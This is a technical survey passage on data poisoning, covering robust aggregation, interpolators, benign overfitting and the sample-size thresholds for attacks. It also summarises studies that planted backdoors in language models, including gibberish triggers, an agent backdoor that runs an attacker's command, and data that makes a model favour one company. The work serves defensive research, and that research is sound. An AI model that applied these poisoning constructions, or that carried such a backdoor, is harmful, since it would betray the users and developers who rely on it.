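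An overparameterised model can usually fit every training point exactly, including the poisoned ones. This changes what the attacker has to do and what damage is possible, but it does not by itself determine whether training produces the model the attacker wants.

### When the model can fit poison and clean data together

When d is at least N, random feature vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so some model fits all N points. This protects the clipped mean from arbitrary manipulation, though the argument for this is not in Hoang's paper.

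Each clipped gradient is a multiple of its point's feature vector. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, these multiples add up to zero only when every one of them is zero, so the clipped mean is zero only at a model that fits every point. To hold the model at a target that misfits clean points, an attacker therefore has to make the feature vectors dependent. A weighted sum of the poisoned feature vectors must cancel the sum of the clipped clean gradients, which is itself a weighted sum of clean feature vectors.

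For example, suppose a model with three parameters is trained on two clean points, one with features (1, 0, 0) and label 2 and the other with features (0, 1, 0) and label 1. The attacker's target is (−10, 10, 0). Adding a poisoned point with features (1, 1, 1) and label 0 doesn't bring least squares to the target. The target fits that point exactly, but (2, 1, −3) fits all three points, so least squares returns (2, 1, −3), which has the first two weights right. A poisoned point with features (12, −9, 0) and label −211 does bring least squares to the target, because its gradient there cancels the sum of the clean points' gradients, (−12, 9, 0).

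The attacker has to know the clean data to write such a point. With 10,000 clean points and a million parameters, an attacker might guess the direction from the true model to the target. But when each clean gradient is scaled to length 1, their sum has only 8% of its length along that direction. The rest comes from the random directions of the individual clean points. Even an attacker who knows all the clean points gains less control than before, because the loss is flat over a wide region around the target and training stops where it first reaches that region.

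The geometric median doesn't have this protection. If the poisoned points have random features and fit the target exactly, the target is stationary, but it is unstable because the model can move perpendicular to all the poisoned features and fit the clean points better. But the attack with many copies of one point still works. When d is above H, about 2√H copies are enough for any pattern of clean labels, provided their gradient is short. With 10,000 clean points, that is about 200 copies.

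### The minimum-norm interpolator

An interpolator is a model that fits every training point exactly. When d is larger than N, there are infinitely many interpolators, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm interpolator. This happens because each step adds multiples of the training points' feature vectors to the weights, and only the shortest interpolator is a weighted sum of those vectors.

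*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows more generally that any training method that builds its weights from the feature vectors and fits every point ends at this model. This holds for any loss, as long as each example's loss is zero only at an exact fit. The Huber losses behind the clipped mean meet this condition. When the feature vectors are independent, the clipped mean therefore ends at the same model as undefended gradient descent, although clipping changes how long training takes.

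A single poisoned point can move this model arbitrarily far, even with a small gradient. If a point has a feature vector of length 0.001 and a label of 1, any model that fits it must have a weight vector of length at least 1000. In the example above, adding a point with features (0, 0, 0.001) and label 1 changes the interpolator from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1000). Least squares with plenty of data would barely change, because the point's gradient is small.

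A trainer can easily reject short feature vectors, but two poisoned points of ordinary length can do the same damage. If their feature vectors are 0.001 apart and their labels differ by 1, every interpolator again has a weight vector of length at least 1,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the clean data. A check for near-duplicates with conflicting labels would catch this pair.

Stopping early also helps. With 10,000 points, a million standard normal features and the largest stable step size, gradient descent needs on the order of a trillion steps to fit the point of length 0.001. But the attacker can choose a longer vector, which training fits sooner. If training stops after a million steps, one poisoned point perpendicular to the others can still move the model by up to about 0.8 times its label, compared with about a thousandth of the label for a clean point.

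### Wrong labels on isotropic features

An attacker who controls only the labels does much less harm to the interpolator when the features are isotropic and d is far above N. A standard normal feature vector has length about √d, so fitting a label error of size B changes the weights by a vector of length only about B/√d. The changes for P wrong labels are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras they add about PB²/d to the squared error in the parameters.

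Most of the true signal is lost as well, however. The N feature vectors carry information about only N of the d directions, and the minimum-norm interpolator sets the rest to zero. If the label errors are independent of the features and the other labels have no noise, the average squared error is

(1 − N/d) ‖θ*‖² + PB²/(d − N − 1),

where θ* is the true model. The table gives both parts for 10,000 points, 100 of them with labels wrong by 5, and a true model of length 1. A model with all weights at zero has a squared error of 1.

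| Parameters d | Lost signal | Error from wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,100 | 0.01 | 25 | 25 |
| 11,000 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

The wrong labels do the most harm when d is just above N, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every point and needs huge weights to do so. With a million parameters, they do almost no harm, but the model is hardly better than one with all its weights set to zero. Least squares with 5,000 parameters would have an error of 0.25 from the same wrong labels and would lose no signal.

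### Benign overfitting

An interpolator fits the noise in its training labels exactly. It can still predict new examples almost as well as the true model if the features have a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and a great many weak ones. This is called benign overfitting.

Suppose there are 10,000 training points, 100 features with variance 1 and 10 million weak features with variance 0.00001. Each example's weak features form a vector of length about 10 that is nearly perpendicular to the other examples' vectors. The interpolator fits a noisy label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak features to its weights. A new example's weak features hardly overlap with any of these additions, so the additions hardly change its prediction.

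Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determine when this works. Up to constants, the squared error due to label noise of variance σ² is

σ² (k/N + N/R),

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. (R is the square of the sum of the weak variances, divided by the sum of their squares. If they are all equal, it is simply their number.) In the example this gives 0.011σ². With isotropic features there are no weak directions to absorb the noise without losing signal.

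The theorem assumes that the noise has mean zero whatever the features are. An adversary can violate this by making the label errors depend on the strong features. If an attacker again changes 100 labels by 5 in the example, random errors add about 0.003 to the squared error. The errors add about 0.02 if the attacker instead picks the 100 examples with the largest components along one strong direction and gives each error the same sign as that example's component. More data averages out random errors in the strong directions but not these targeted ones, and the damage grows without limit as the label errors get larger.

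An attacker who controls the features can do far more. Shamir proves that, as the weak features become very numerous, the interpolator's weights on the strong features approach a least-squares fit in which each example counts in proportion to

1 / (squared length of its weak features).

Clean examples in this design have a squared length of about 100. A poisoned example with a squared length of 0.01 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a clean one, or as much as all the clean data together. Its label and strong features can have ordinary values.

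Shamir is concerned with models that don't match the data, even when there is no attacker. If the true relationship isn't linear, this weighted fit generally differs from the best linear model, and overfitting stops being benign. In classification, by contrast, a linear classifier that separates the training data still predicts well under some positive rate of random label noise, for almost any distribution of the strong features.

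Newer theory extends the result to other training methods. Optimisers such as Adam can favour interpolators that are shortest by a different measure of length. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove benign overfitting for a large family of such measures and for features that need not be normally distributed. Their proof still requires independent noise with mean zero, so it does not cover adversaries. They also show that when length is the sum of the absolute weights, the error can grow like σ² log N if the features take two values at random, although earlier work had found benign overfitting for normal features.

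### Label errors without assumptions

If the label errors can be arbitrary, the interpolator's squared prediction error is at best on the order of the mean squared label error. When P of the N labels are wrong by B and the rest are exact, that mean is εB².

Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ2 interpolator*, prove an upper bound of this kind for normally distributed features that have enough weak directions. Up to constants, the squared prediction error is at most the larger of the average squared label error and

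‖θ*‖² × (sum of the weak variances) / N.

The first quantity is 0.25 when 1% of the labels are wrong by 5. In the example with 10 million weak features, the second is 0.01‖θ*‖², compared with 0.14‖θ*‖² under Bartlett and colleagues' bound. The theorem's failure probability shrinks exponentially with N, even if the attacker chooses the errors after seeing the features.

In *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020) extend the analysis to other measures of length and prove a matching lower bound. Their attacker hides part of the true model. For example, if the true model is v, subtracting v·x from every label makes the data look as if all the true weights were zero. The average squared change to the labels equals the signal's variance, and no method can distinguish theultimate data from clean data with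 zero weights. A budget of 0.25 per label, spread over all the labels in this way, produces a squared error of about 0.25.

The lower bound doesn't apply to an attacker who can change only a few labels. Interpolation is a poor choice against such an attacker because it fits every wrong label, so its error can grow with B. With enough data and few enough wrong labels, the error of least absolute deviations doesn't grow with B.

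### Replacing d with a count of nonzero weights

Recovering the true model from fewer points than parameters requires restricting what the model can be. The most common restriction is sparsity, where only s of the d weights are nonzero.

Chinot and colleagues analyse the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse models. For well-behaved normal features, its squared error is of the order of the average squared label error if

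s log(d/N) is below a small multiple of N,

and d exceeds N by a logarithmic factor. Without label errors, it recovers the true model exactly. If there are too many nonzero weights, the bound gains a term that depends on the size of the true weights:

(sum of absolute true weights)² × log(d/N) / N.

The interpolator needs no tuning, but its error bound is weaker than that of a well-tuned fit when the noise is independent and normal. In that case, a fit with a well-chosen penalty on the absolute values of the weights has a squared error of order σ² s log(d/s)/N, which shrinks as data accumulates, while the interpolator's bound stays at σ².

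Other kinds of structure also reduce the number of points needed. If the million weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same five patterns, the required number of points is proportional to 5 × 1,000 instead of a million.

These results all assume clean features. When the attacker can also corrupt the features, Gao's exponential-time estimator still benefits from sparsity, because its bound depends on s ln(ed/s) instead of d. A rough calculation for features with known covariance shows why fast methods need more data.

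A filter for sparse models has to find excess variance along directions with at most s nonzero coordinates. With N points and d parameters, chance changes the sample variance over all such directions by about √(s ln(d/s)/N). Poisoned points that shift the average gradient by ε add only about ε to the variance, so detecting them by searching all these directions takes about s ln(d/s)/ε² points. But with a million parameters and 100 nonzero weights, the search has to check about 10⁴⁴² sets of coordinates.

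A fast method can replace this search with a convex problem. A sparse direction v corresponds to the matrix vvᵀ, and the absolute values of this matrix's entries sum to at most s. The convex problem also allows other matrices within this limit. Each entry of the sample covariance fluctuates by about √(ln d/N), so chance can contribute up to s√(ln d/N) to the result. Keeping this below ε takes about s² ln d/ε² points.

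For a million parameters, 100 nonzero weights and 1% poison, ignoring constants:

| Method | Points |
|---|---|
| Sparse, unlimited computing time | 10 million |
| Sparse, convex search | 1.4 billion |
| Fast filter that ignores sparsity | 10 billion |

All three sample sizes exceed the number of parameters because a small ε requires a very accurate estimate. Keeping the error bounded at a small constant ε takes only a constant multiple of about 1,000 points for the exhaustive search and 140,000 for the convex one, and both totals can be well below a million. The convex search stops being worthwhile at around 270 nonzero weights, where s² ln d reaches d.

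### Effective dimension

Features with rapidly shrinking variances also reduce the amount of data needed, if the trainer adds a ridge penalty. This penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, added to the average loss. It shrinks the weights in directions where the variance is well below λ and leaves the others almost unchanged. The effective dimension counts the directions that remain:

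sum over all directions of v/(v + λ), where v is the variance in that direction.

Without poison, 10,000 clean points are plenty for a model with a million parameters if the variance in the kth direction is 1/k². A penalty of λ = 0.0001 then gives an effective dimension of 157, so label noise adds at most about 0.016σ² to the squared prediction error. Shrinking the weights adds at most (λ/4)‖θ*‖².

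With these features, the alignment between clean gradients depends on the direction of the model's error, so the threshold for the geometric median can't be found by simply replacing d with the effective dimension. To hold an error along the kth direction, the attacker needs about 0.62H/k poisoned points, ignoring the √H floor. That is 6% of H for the 10th direction and 0.6% for the 100th, compared with 0.08% for a million isotropic features. Strong directions are therefore much safer than the parameter count suggests, but weak ones are not, and an attacker who can move the model arbitrarily far along one can still ruin its predictions.

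### How far a ridge penalty limits the attacker

A ridge penalty also limits the length of the weight vector. At the minimum, the penalty term can't exceed the total loss when all weights are zero, which is half the average squared label. So if the trainer caps the labels at M in absolute value, ridge regression never produces a weight vector longer than M/√λ, whatever features the attacker chooses.

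This removes the danger from tiny feature vectors. A poisoned point that is perpendicular to the others and has label y can add a weight of length at most

|y| / (2√(λN)).

With 10,000 points and λ = 0.01, that is 0.05|y|, where the unpenalised interpolator had no limit.

Hoang considers the same penalty with robust aggregation. Each training step then uses λθ plus the robust average of the example gradients, so a target t is stationary only if that average equals −λt. Hoang argues informally that the penalty has little effect on targets much shorter than 1/λ but can rule out longer ones. The second claim follows directly for the clipped mean, because its output is never longer than Δ, so a stationary t can't be longer than Δ/λ. With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the limit is 100.

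The geometric median appears to have no such limit. Using gradient inversion, the attacker can give every poisoned point the gradient −λt at the target. The geometric median is then −λt if the unit vectors pointing from −λt to the clean gradients sum to a vector of length at most P. Clean gradients at a distant target are about √d times as long as t, so an offset of λt barely changes their directions. With 100,000 clean points, a million isotropic features and λ = 0.01, about 330 poisoned points can hold the model at a distant target, with or without the penalty.

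A stronger penalty can even help an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, an input pattern that triggers a chosen prediction. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) study ridge regression on standard normal features with labels of +1 and −1. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to some examples labelled −1 and relabels them +1. They calculate the model's output on new examples with the pattern, in the limit where N and d grow at a fixed ratio.

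A larger penalty always reduces the model's weight on the pattern. But with about 77 points per parameter and 1% poison, it tends to increase the share of triggered examples that the model labels +1. The poison adds variance along the pattern, so the penalty shrinks the weight there proportionally less than the random weights elsewhere, which gives the pattern more relative influence on the label. Granziol and Flynn saw the same tendency in a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

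### Heavy-tailed features and the order of limits

The number of points per parameter also determines how quickly the damage fades as poison becomes rarer. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* calculates this rate for a regression in which every example has only one nonzero feature, at a random coordinate. The ratio d/N can be above or below 1.

The squared size of a clean feature is d times a random number U, which exceeds any u above 1 with probability u^(−q). A smaller tail parameter q makes extreme values more common. The trainer caps each example's contribution at a level τ. A poisoned example has a feature of ordinary size and a label error proportional to τ, which keeps its contribution under the cap. Raising τ preserves more information from large clean examples but also lets poisoned examples contribute more, so the trainer picks the τ that minimizes the total harm.

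The best cap depends on the number of points per parameter. If d/N stays fixed while ε goes to zero, each weight has only a few examples:

1. A fraction of order τ^(−q) of the weights have a clean example above the cap, and these weights are off by a constant amount.
2. A fraction of order ε have a poisoned example. The few clean examples can't outweigh it, so the error is of order τ and its square is τ².
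3. The excess error is therefore of order τ^(−q) + ετ². The best τ is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), which leaves an error of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

If the amount of data per parameter grows without limit before ε goes to zero, every weight has many clean and many poisoned examples:

1. The cap shifts every weight by about τ^(−(q−1)), the average amount it cuts from the clean examples.
2. The poison is diluted by the clean examples and shifts every weight by about ετ.
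3. The excess error is of the order of the square of the combined shift. The best τ is of order ε^(−1/q), which leaves an error of order ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 3 the exponents are 3/5 and 4/3. Ignoring constants:

| Poisoned fraction ε | Fixed number of points per parameter | Ample data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

At 1% poison, the best cap is about 2.5 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The error is about 29 times larger with a fixed number of points per parameter than with ample data. Removing 90% of the poison reduces the error by a factor of 4 with a fixed number of points per parameter and by a factor of 22 with ample data.

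The two limits give different answers because the effect of poison depends on the number of poisoned points per parameter, P/d. When P/d is below 1, poison ruins a few weights and misses the rest, whereas when it is far above 1, poison shifts all of them slightly. A few large errors add more to the squared error than many small ones with the same total. The ample-data formula applies only when P/d is far above 1, which at 1% poison means well over 100 points per parameter. In any overparameterised model, P/d is below 1. The ample-data exponent is the larger of the two unless the tails are very heavy, with q below about 1.24.

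Simulations confirmed both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. For q = 2, the exponent fitted over a fixed range of ε fell smoothly from 1, its value when data is ample, to 0.5 as the number of parameters per point increased.

These exponents apply to one kind of attack, which spreads its points evenly over the coordinates. They describe the average error over all the weights, so they are of little use for predicting the error when an attacker concentrates on one weight. The theory also doesn't cover examples with many nonzero features, which make up most real datasets.

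### Pre-training curves for language models

The same paper reports pre-training experiments on language models similar to OLMo, an open model family. Each poisoned model has a clean counterpart with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. The experiments measure harm as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text that neither model has seen. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. The increase approximately followed a power law, Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent *a*.

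A smooth training objective would generally give an exponent of 2. Near the best clean model, a small poisoned fraction ε moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. The paper proves this and concludes that a fractional exponent needs another explanation, such as heavy tails combined with a cap that depends on ε.

In language models, the length of training might act as the cap. Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the loss curves only slightly, so stopping after time T leaves those directions mostly untrained. If the remaining clean error falls like T^(−β) and the influence of poison grows like T^γ, balancing the two gives an exponent of 2β/(β + γ). In a model with 168 million parameters, the measured curvatures had a heavy-tailed distribution.

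The fitted exponent and the factor C both changed during training, and both were larger for larger models at a comparable stage. Under the fitted law, poisoning therefore harms larger models more when the poisoned fraction is high, but the harm falls faster as that fraction shrinks.

The link between the regression and these curves is still a hypothesis. It treats training as a quadratic problem around a late checkpoint and assumes that the experiments stopped near when the two effects balance. The derivation also uses the ample-data limit, so the power law may change once ε falls below the effective number of parameters per training example.

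## Do these thresholds hold for neural networks and language models?

No one has proved that these thresholds hold for neural networks or language models. For a classifier with K classes, Hoang's reasoning suggests that arbitrary manipulation under the geometric median becomes possible once the number of parameters d reaches the order of KH²/P², roughly K times the threshold for linear regression. Most experiments on language models have instead tested hidden triggers planted during training without defenses against poisoning. For such triggers, the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data.

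### Several directions per example

In linear regression, an example's gradient lies along the same line whatever its label. In a network with K classes, each input has K possible gradients, one per label, which span at most K dimensions. Clean gradients can therefore align with each other in more ways.

Hoang assumes these directions are random, scales each clean gradient to length 1, and bounds the length of their average. The bound is 1,150√(K ln(1 + K)/d) for K classes and d parameters. An average of unit vectors is never longer than 1, so for ten classes the bound gives no information about networks with fewer than 32 million parameters.

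A shorter argument, not in Hoang's paper, removes the constant and the logarithm. Let e be the unit vector in the direction of the average gradient. If a unit vector lies in the span of K directions, its dot product with e is at most the length of e's projection onto that span. For random directions, the squared length of that projection averages K/d, so the average gradient has length at most √(K/d).

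As in linear regression, the length of the sum of the scaled clean gradients then decides how many poisoned points with zero gradient the attacker needs. That is at most about

P = √(H + KH²/d)

points. When the second term dominates, this gives the threshold d = KH²/P². With one poisoned point per hundred clean ones, the threshold is 100,000 parameters for ten classes. For a language model that picks the next token (a word or part of one) from a list of 100,000, it is a billion, if each prediction counts as one example. If a document of 1,000 tokens counts as one example, its gradient can span 100 million directions, and the threshold rises to a trillion. Hoang suggests that model sizes should not exceed the billions of parameters in highly adversarial settings such as language processing.

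A proof for neural networks would have to close two gaps. First, real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions, because they depend on the architecture and the data. If clean gradients share some directions, they align better and the attacker needs more points, so Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher. Second, there may be no data point that produces a given gradient in a network. This matters less for the geometric median when a network predicts numbers with squared loss, because an attacker can get a gradient of exactly zero by labeling an input with the target network's own output.

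Hoang's experiments on MNIST don't fill these gaps, since they trained only a linear classifier.

### One gradient per source

A trainer who knows where the data comes from can average the gradients within each source, such as a user account, and apply the robust rule to these averages. H and P are then the numbers of clean and hostile sources, and a hostile source gains no extra influence by submitting more data.

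If each clean source supplies n points, its average gradient is a weighted sum of n feature vectors, so it lies in an n-dimensional space and carries more information than the gradient from a single point. Hoang conjectures that for linear models the attack then works once d is of order nH²/P², ignoring logarithmic factors. If the sources supply different numbers of points, the square of the average of √n across sources replaces n.

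Hoang leaves this unproved because the part of the original proof that controls random fluctuations doesn't carry over directly. For isotropic features, a different argument seems to be enough. By the projection argument, the average scaled gradient has length at most √(n/d). Changing one source changes the length of the sum by at most 2, so a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality limits the fluctuations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can make a given target stationary if P is at least

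√(H + nH²/d) + √(2H ln(1/δ)).

With a million clean points and 10,000 parameters, an attacker needs about 8,040 poisoned points if the trainer pools the data, and 81 accounts could supply them at 100 points each. If the clean points come from 10,000 accounts and the trainer aggregates by account, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts. Whether aggregating by account is safer in practice depends on how hard it is to open fake accounts. Honest sources may also disagree, as users of a recommendation system do, and Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that such disagreement makes poisoning easier.

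### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a more general limit that depends on the difficulty of the task instead of the number of parameters. For a given test input in a classification problem, let n₀ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can usually classify that input correctly. They conjecture that no method trained on N examples can withstand more than about N/n₀ poisoned ones when the attacker knows the clean distribution and can add and remove examples.

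The conjecture holds when a learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. The learner needs about m examples before a given input is likely to appear in the training data, and the attacker only has to corrupt the 1/m of the data that concerns that input. The same is true of regression when each clean example gives information about only one weight.

For normally distributed features, the conjecture seems too pessimistic. Predicting the label of one typical test input to within about one standard deviation of the noise takes on the order of d clean examples. With a million training points and d = 10,000 parameters, the limit under the conjecture would be around 100 poisoned points. But an attacker needs about 3,200 to make two models indistinguishable when their predictions at that input differ by one standard deviation. With plentiful data, Gao's estimator withstands a poisoned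 fraction of this order, 1/√d.

The difference comes from how evidence accumulates across examples. If two possible data distributions have total variation distance D, an attacker needs to corrupt about DN of the N training examples to make the distributions look the same. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about 1/D clean examples to tell them apart. That number is also enough when a few examples can identify the right distribution, as in memorisation. When every example carries a little noisy evidence, the learner needs about 1/D². If n₀ is the number of clean examples needed, the attacker must then corrupt about N/√n₀ examples, which is far more than N/n₀.

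The conjecture does not cover regression, so this is not a counterexample. But the same gap seems to arise in classification when the centres of two normal classes are almost equally far from the test input. Wang and colleagues report that they verified the conjecture for normal classes, but their result for clean data is only a lower bound on n₀.

If the conjecture is true, a simple defence is optimal up to a constant factor. The trainer divides the data into N/n₀ groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only one group. A method that learns from fewer examples allows more groups, so the vote can tolerate more poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues doubled the number this defence provably tolerates on CIFAR-10, and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, by changing only the data augmentation.

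Hoang cites the conjecture to support the view that larger models are more vulnerable. But n₀ refers to the most efficient learning method, and a larger network sometimes needs fewer examples than a smaller one.

The conjecture also concerns one prediction at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that an attacker who wants to damage predictions in general must use a single set of poisoned points for all of them. The size of that set can't be found by averaging the number of points needed for each test input separately.

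### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The largest published test of poisoning during pre-training found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the size of the model or its dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

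The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference. If the number needed had grown in proportion to H/√d, as it does for the geometric median when clean data is plentiful, the largest model would have needed almost five times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

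The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch language.

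*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more.

### Why a hidden trigger is different

An attacker who wants to change the whole model has to outweigh the clean data, but that data may barely constrain how the model responds to a hidden trigger. For a linear example, take the three clean points with true weights (2, 1) and add a third feature, the trigger, which is zero in all of them. If the attacker adds one point with features (1, 1, 1) and label −97, least squares returns (2, 1, −100). The model is exactly right on every input without the trigger and wrong by 100 on inputs with it.

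More clean data wouldn't help, because its gradients have no component along the trigger's weight. If training passes through the data once with a fixed step per example, only the poisoned examples change that weight, so the result depends on P and not on H. In a real network, clean text also changes the weights that store a backdoor, which may be why clean training weakens it.

These experiments used ordinary training, which averages gradients, so they don't test the thresholds for robust aggregation. The linear example suggests that robust aggregation could fail here too. The clipped mean also ends at (2, 1, −100), since this model fits all four points. The geometric median can stop at the clean model, where the three clean gradients are zero and outnumber the poisoned one. But with noisy labels, the clean gradients aren't zero there, and the geometric median keeps moving the trigger's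 weight towards the attacker's value.

Clean data offers some resistance if it does vary along the trigger's direction. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a model of this kind with unlimited data. The attacker adds a pattern to a fraction ε of the examples in one class and changes their labels. For a linear classifier, the strength of the pattern has to grow like 1/√ε as poison becomes rarer. For a classifier that also learns a quadratic feature aligned with the pattern, it has to grow only like 1/ε^(1/4). If the poison becomes 100 times rarer, the pattern has to be 10 times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3 times as strong for the quadratic one.

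Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of documents, but it explains only part of the near-constancy. A 22-fold drop in the poisoned fraction would still require a pattern 2.2 times as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, a copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

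Extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when none or all were poisoned.

The effect also occurred in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 digits between 0 and 4 with a white patch and labelled them 7. The classifier then classified 10% of other digits with the patch as 7s. That rose to 61% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits between 0 and 4 without the patch. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to occur. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero.

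To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a ridge regression with two features, the task (writing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let u be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones except for the trigger and the trait, the regression minimises

P(u + v − 1)² + Hu² + au² + cv².

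The first term fits the poisoned examples, which have both features and should show the full trait. The second fits the clean ones, which have only the task and should show none of it. The last two are the penalty. The task is a much larger feature than a name, so a small weight on it is enough and *a* is much smaller than c. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + H)).

Without clean data, the simplest explanation is that the task causes the trait, and v stays close to zero. Clean examples rule that out, so the trigger must explain the trait. With *a* = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, v rises from 3% with no clean examples to 76% with 100,000. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the close match to the measured 72% doesn't test the theory. When the clean data matches the poisoned data less well, they multiply H by a number between 0 and 1.

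The earlier linear example behaves the same way. When least squares is trained from zero on the poisoned point alone, it divides the label of −97 equally among the three weights, so the trigger's weight is only about −32. Adding the clean points fixes the first two weights and pushes the third, the trigger's, to −100.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts poisoned examples alone never transmit much of the trait to chat prompts with the trigger, yet 50,000 of them were enough for one of the two language models they tested. They say it also leaves out the effects of very small batches and of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. In the German experiment with the same language model, the effect disappeared under plain gradient descent. The language-model experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so it's unknown whether dilution has this effect in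 pre-training.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Two studies from 2026 point in different directions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor, without a trigger. Both then gave the models further training on clean data. The table compares them with the pre-training experiments on gibberish:

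| Study | Parameters | Clean text | Poison | Result as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | About 20 tokens per parameter, and also 10 and 40 for the two smallest sizes | Same number of documents | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.1% of tokens | Success after clean training rises from 13% to 93% |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | About 40 tokens per parameter | Same share of tokens | Similar at first, but larger models keep less after clean training |

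Only Hu and colleagues changed the model while keeping both the clean and the poisoned data fixed, so their result is the closest to the regression question of what happens when d grows and H and P don't. It fits the prediction that more parameters make poisoning easier, but the cause could be different. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. With a less effective trigger, the success rate rose only from 2% to 10.5%.

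The number of poisoned documents needed also seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In a single run with the less effective trigger and 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell from 20% at a poison rate of 0.1% to about 1% at 0.0005%. The lower rate still meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift towards the favoured company after clean training, and the models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. The results might differ from the other study's because this poison had no trigger, so the later training could act on the same behaviour that the poison changed. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in model size, data and training method.

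The regression thresholds describe something closer to overall harm to a model than to a hidden trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured this harm on clean text, but it too trained models without a defense. None of these language-model studies ran a direct test, which would train networks of different sizes on the same poisoned data using the geometric median or a spectral filter.
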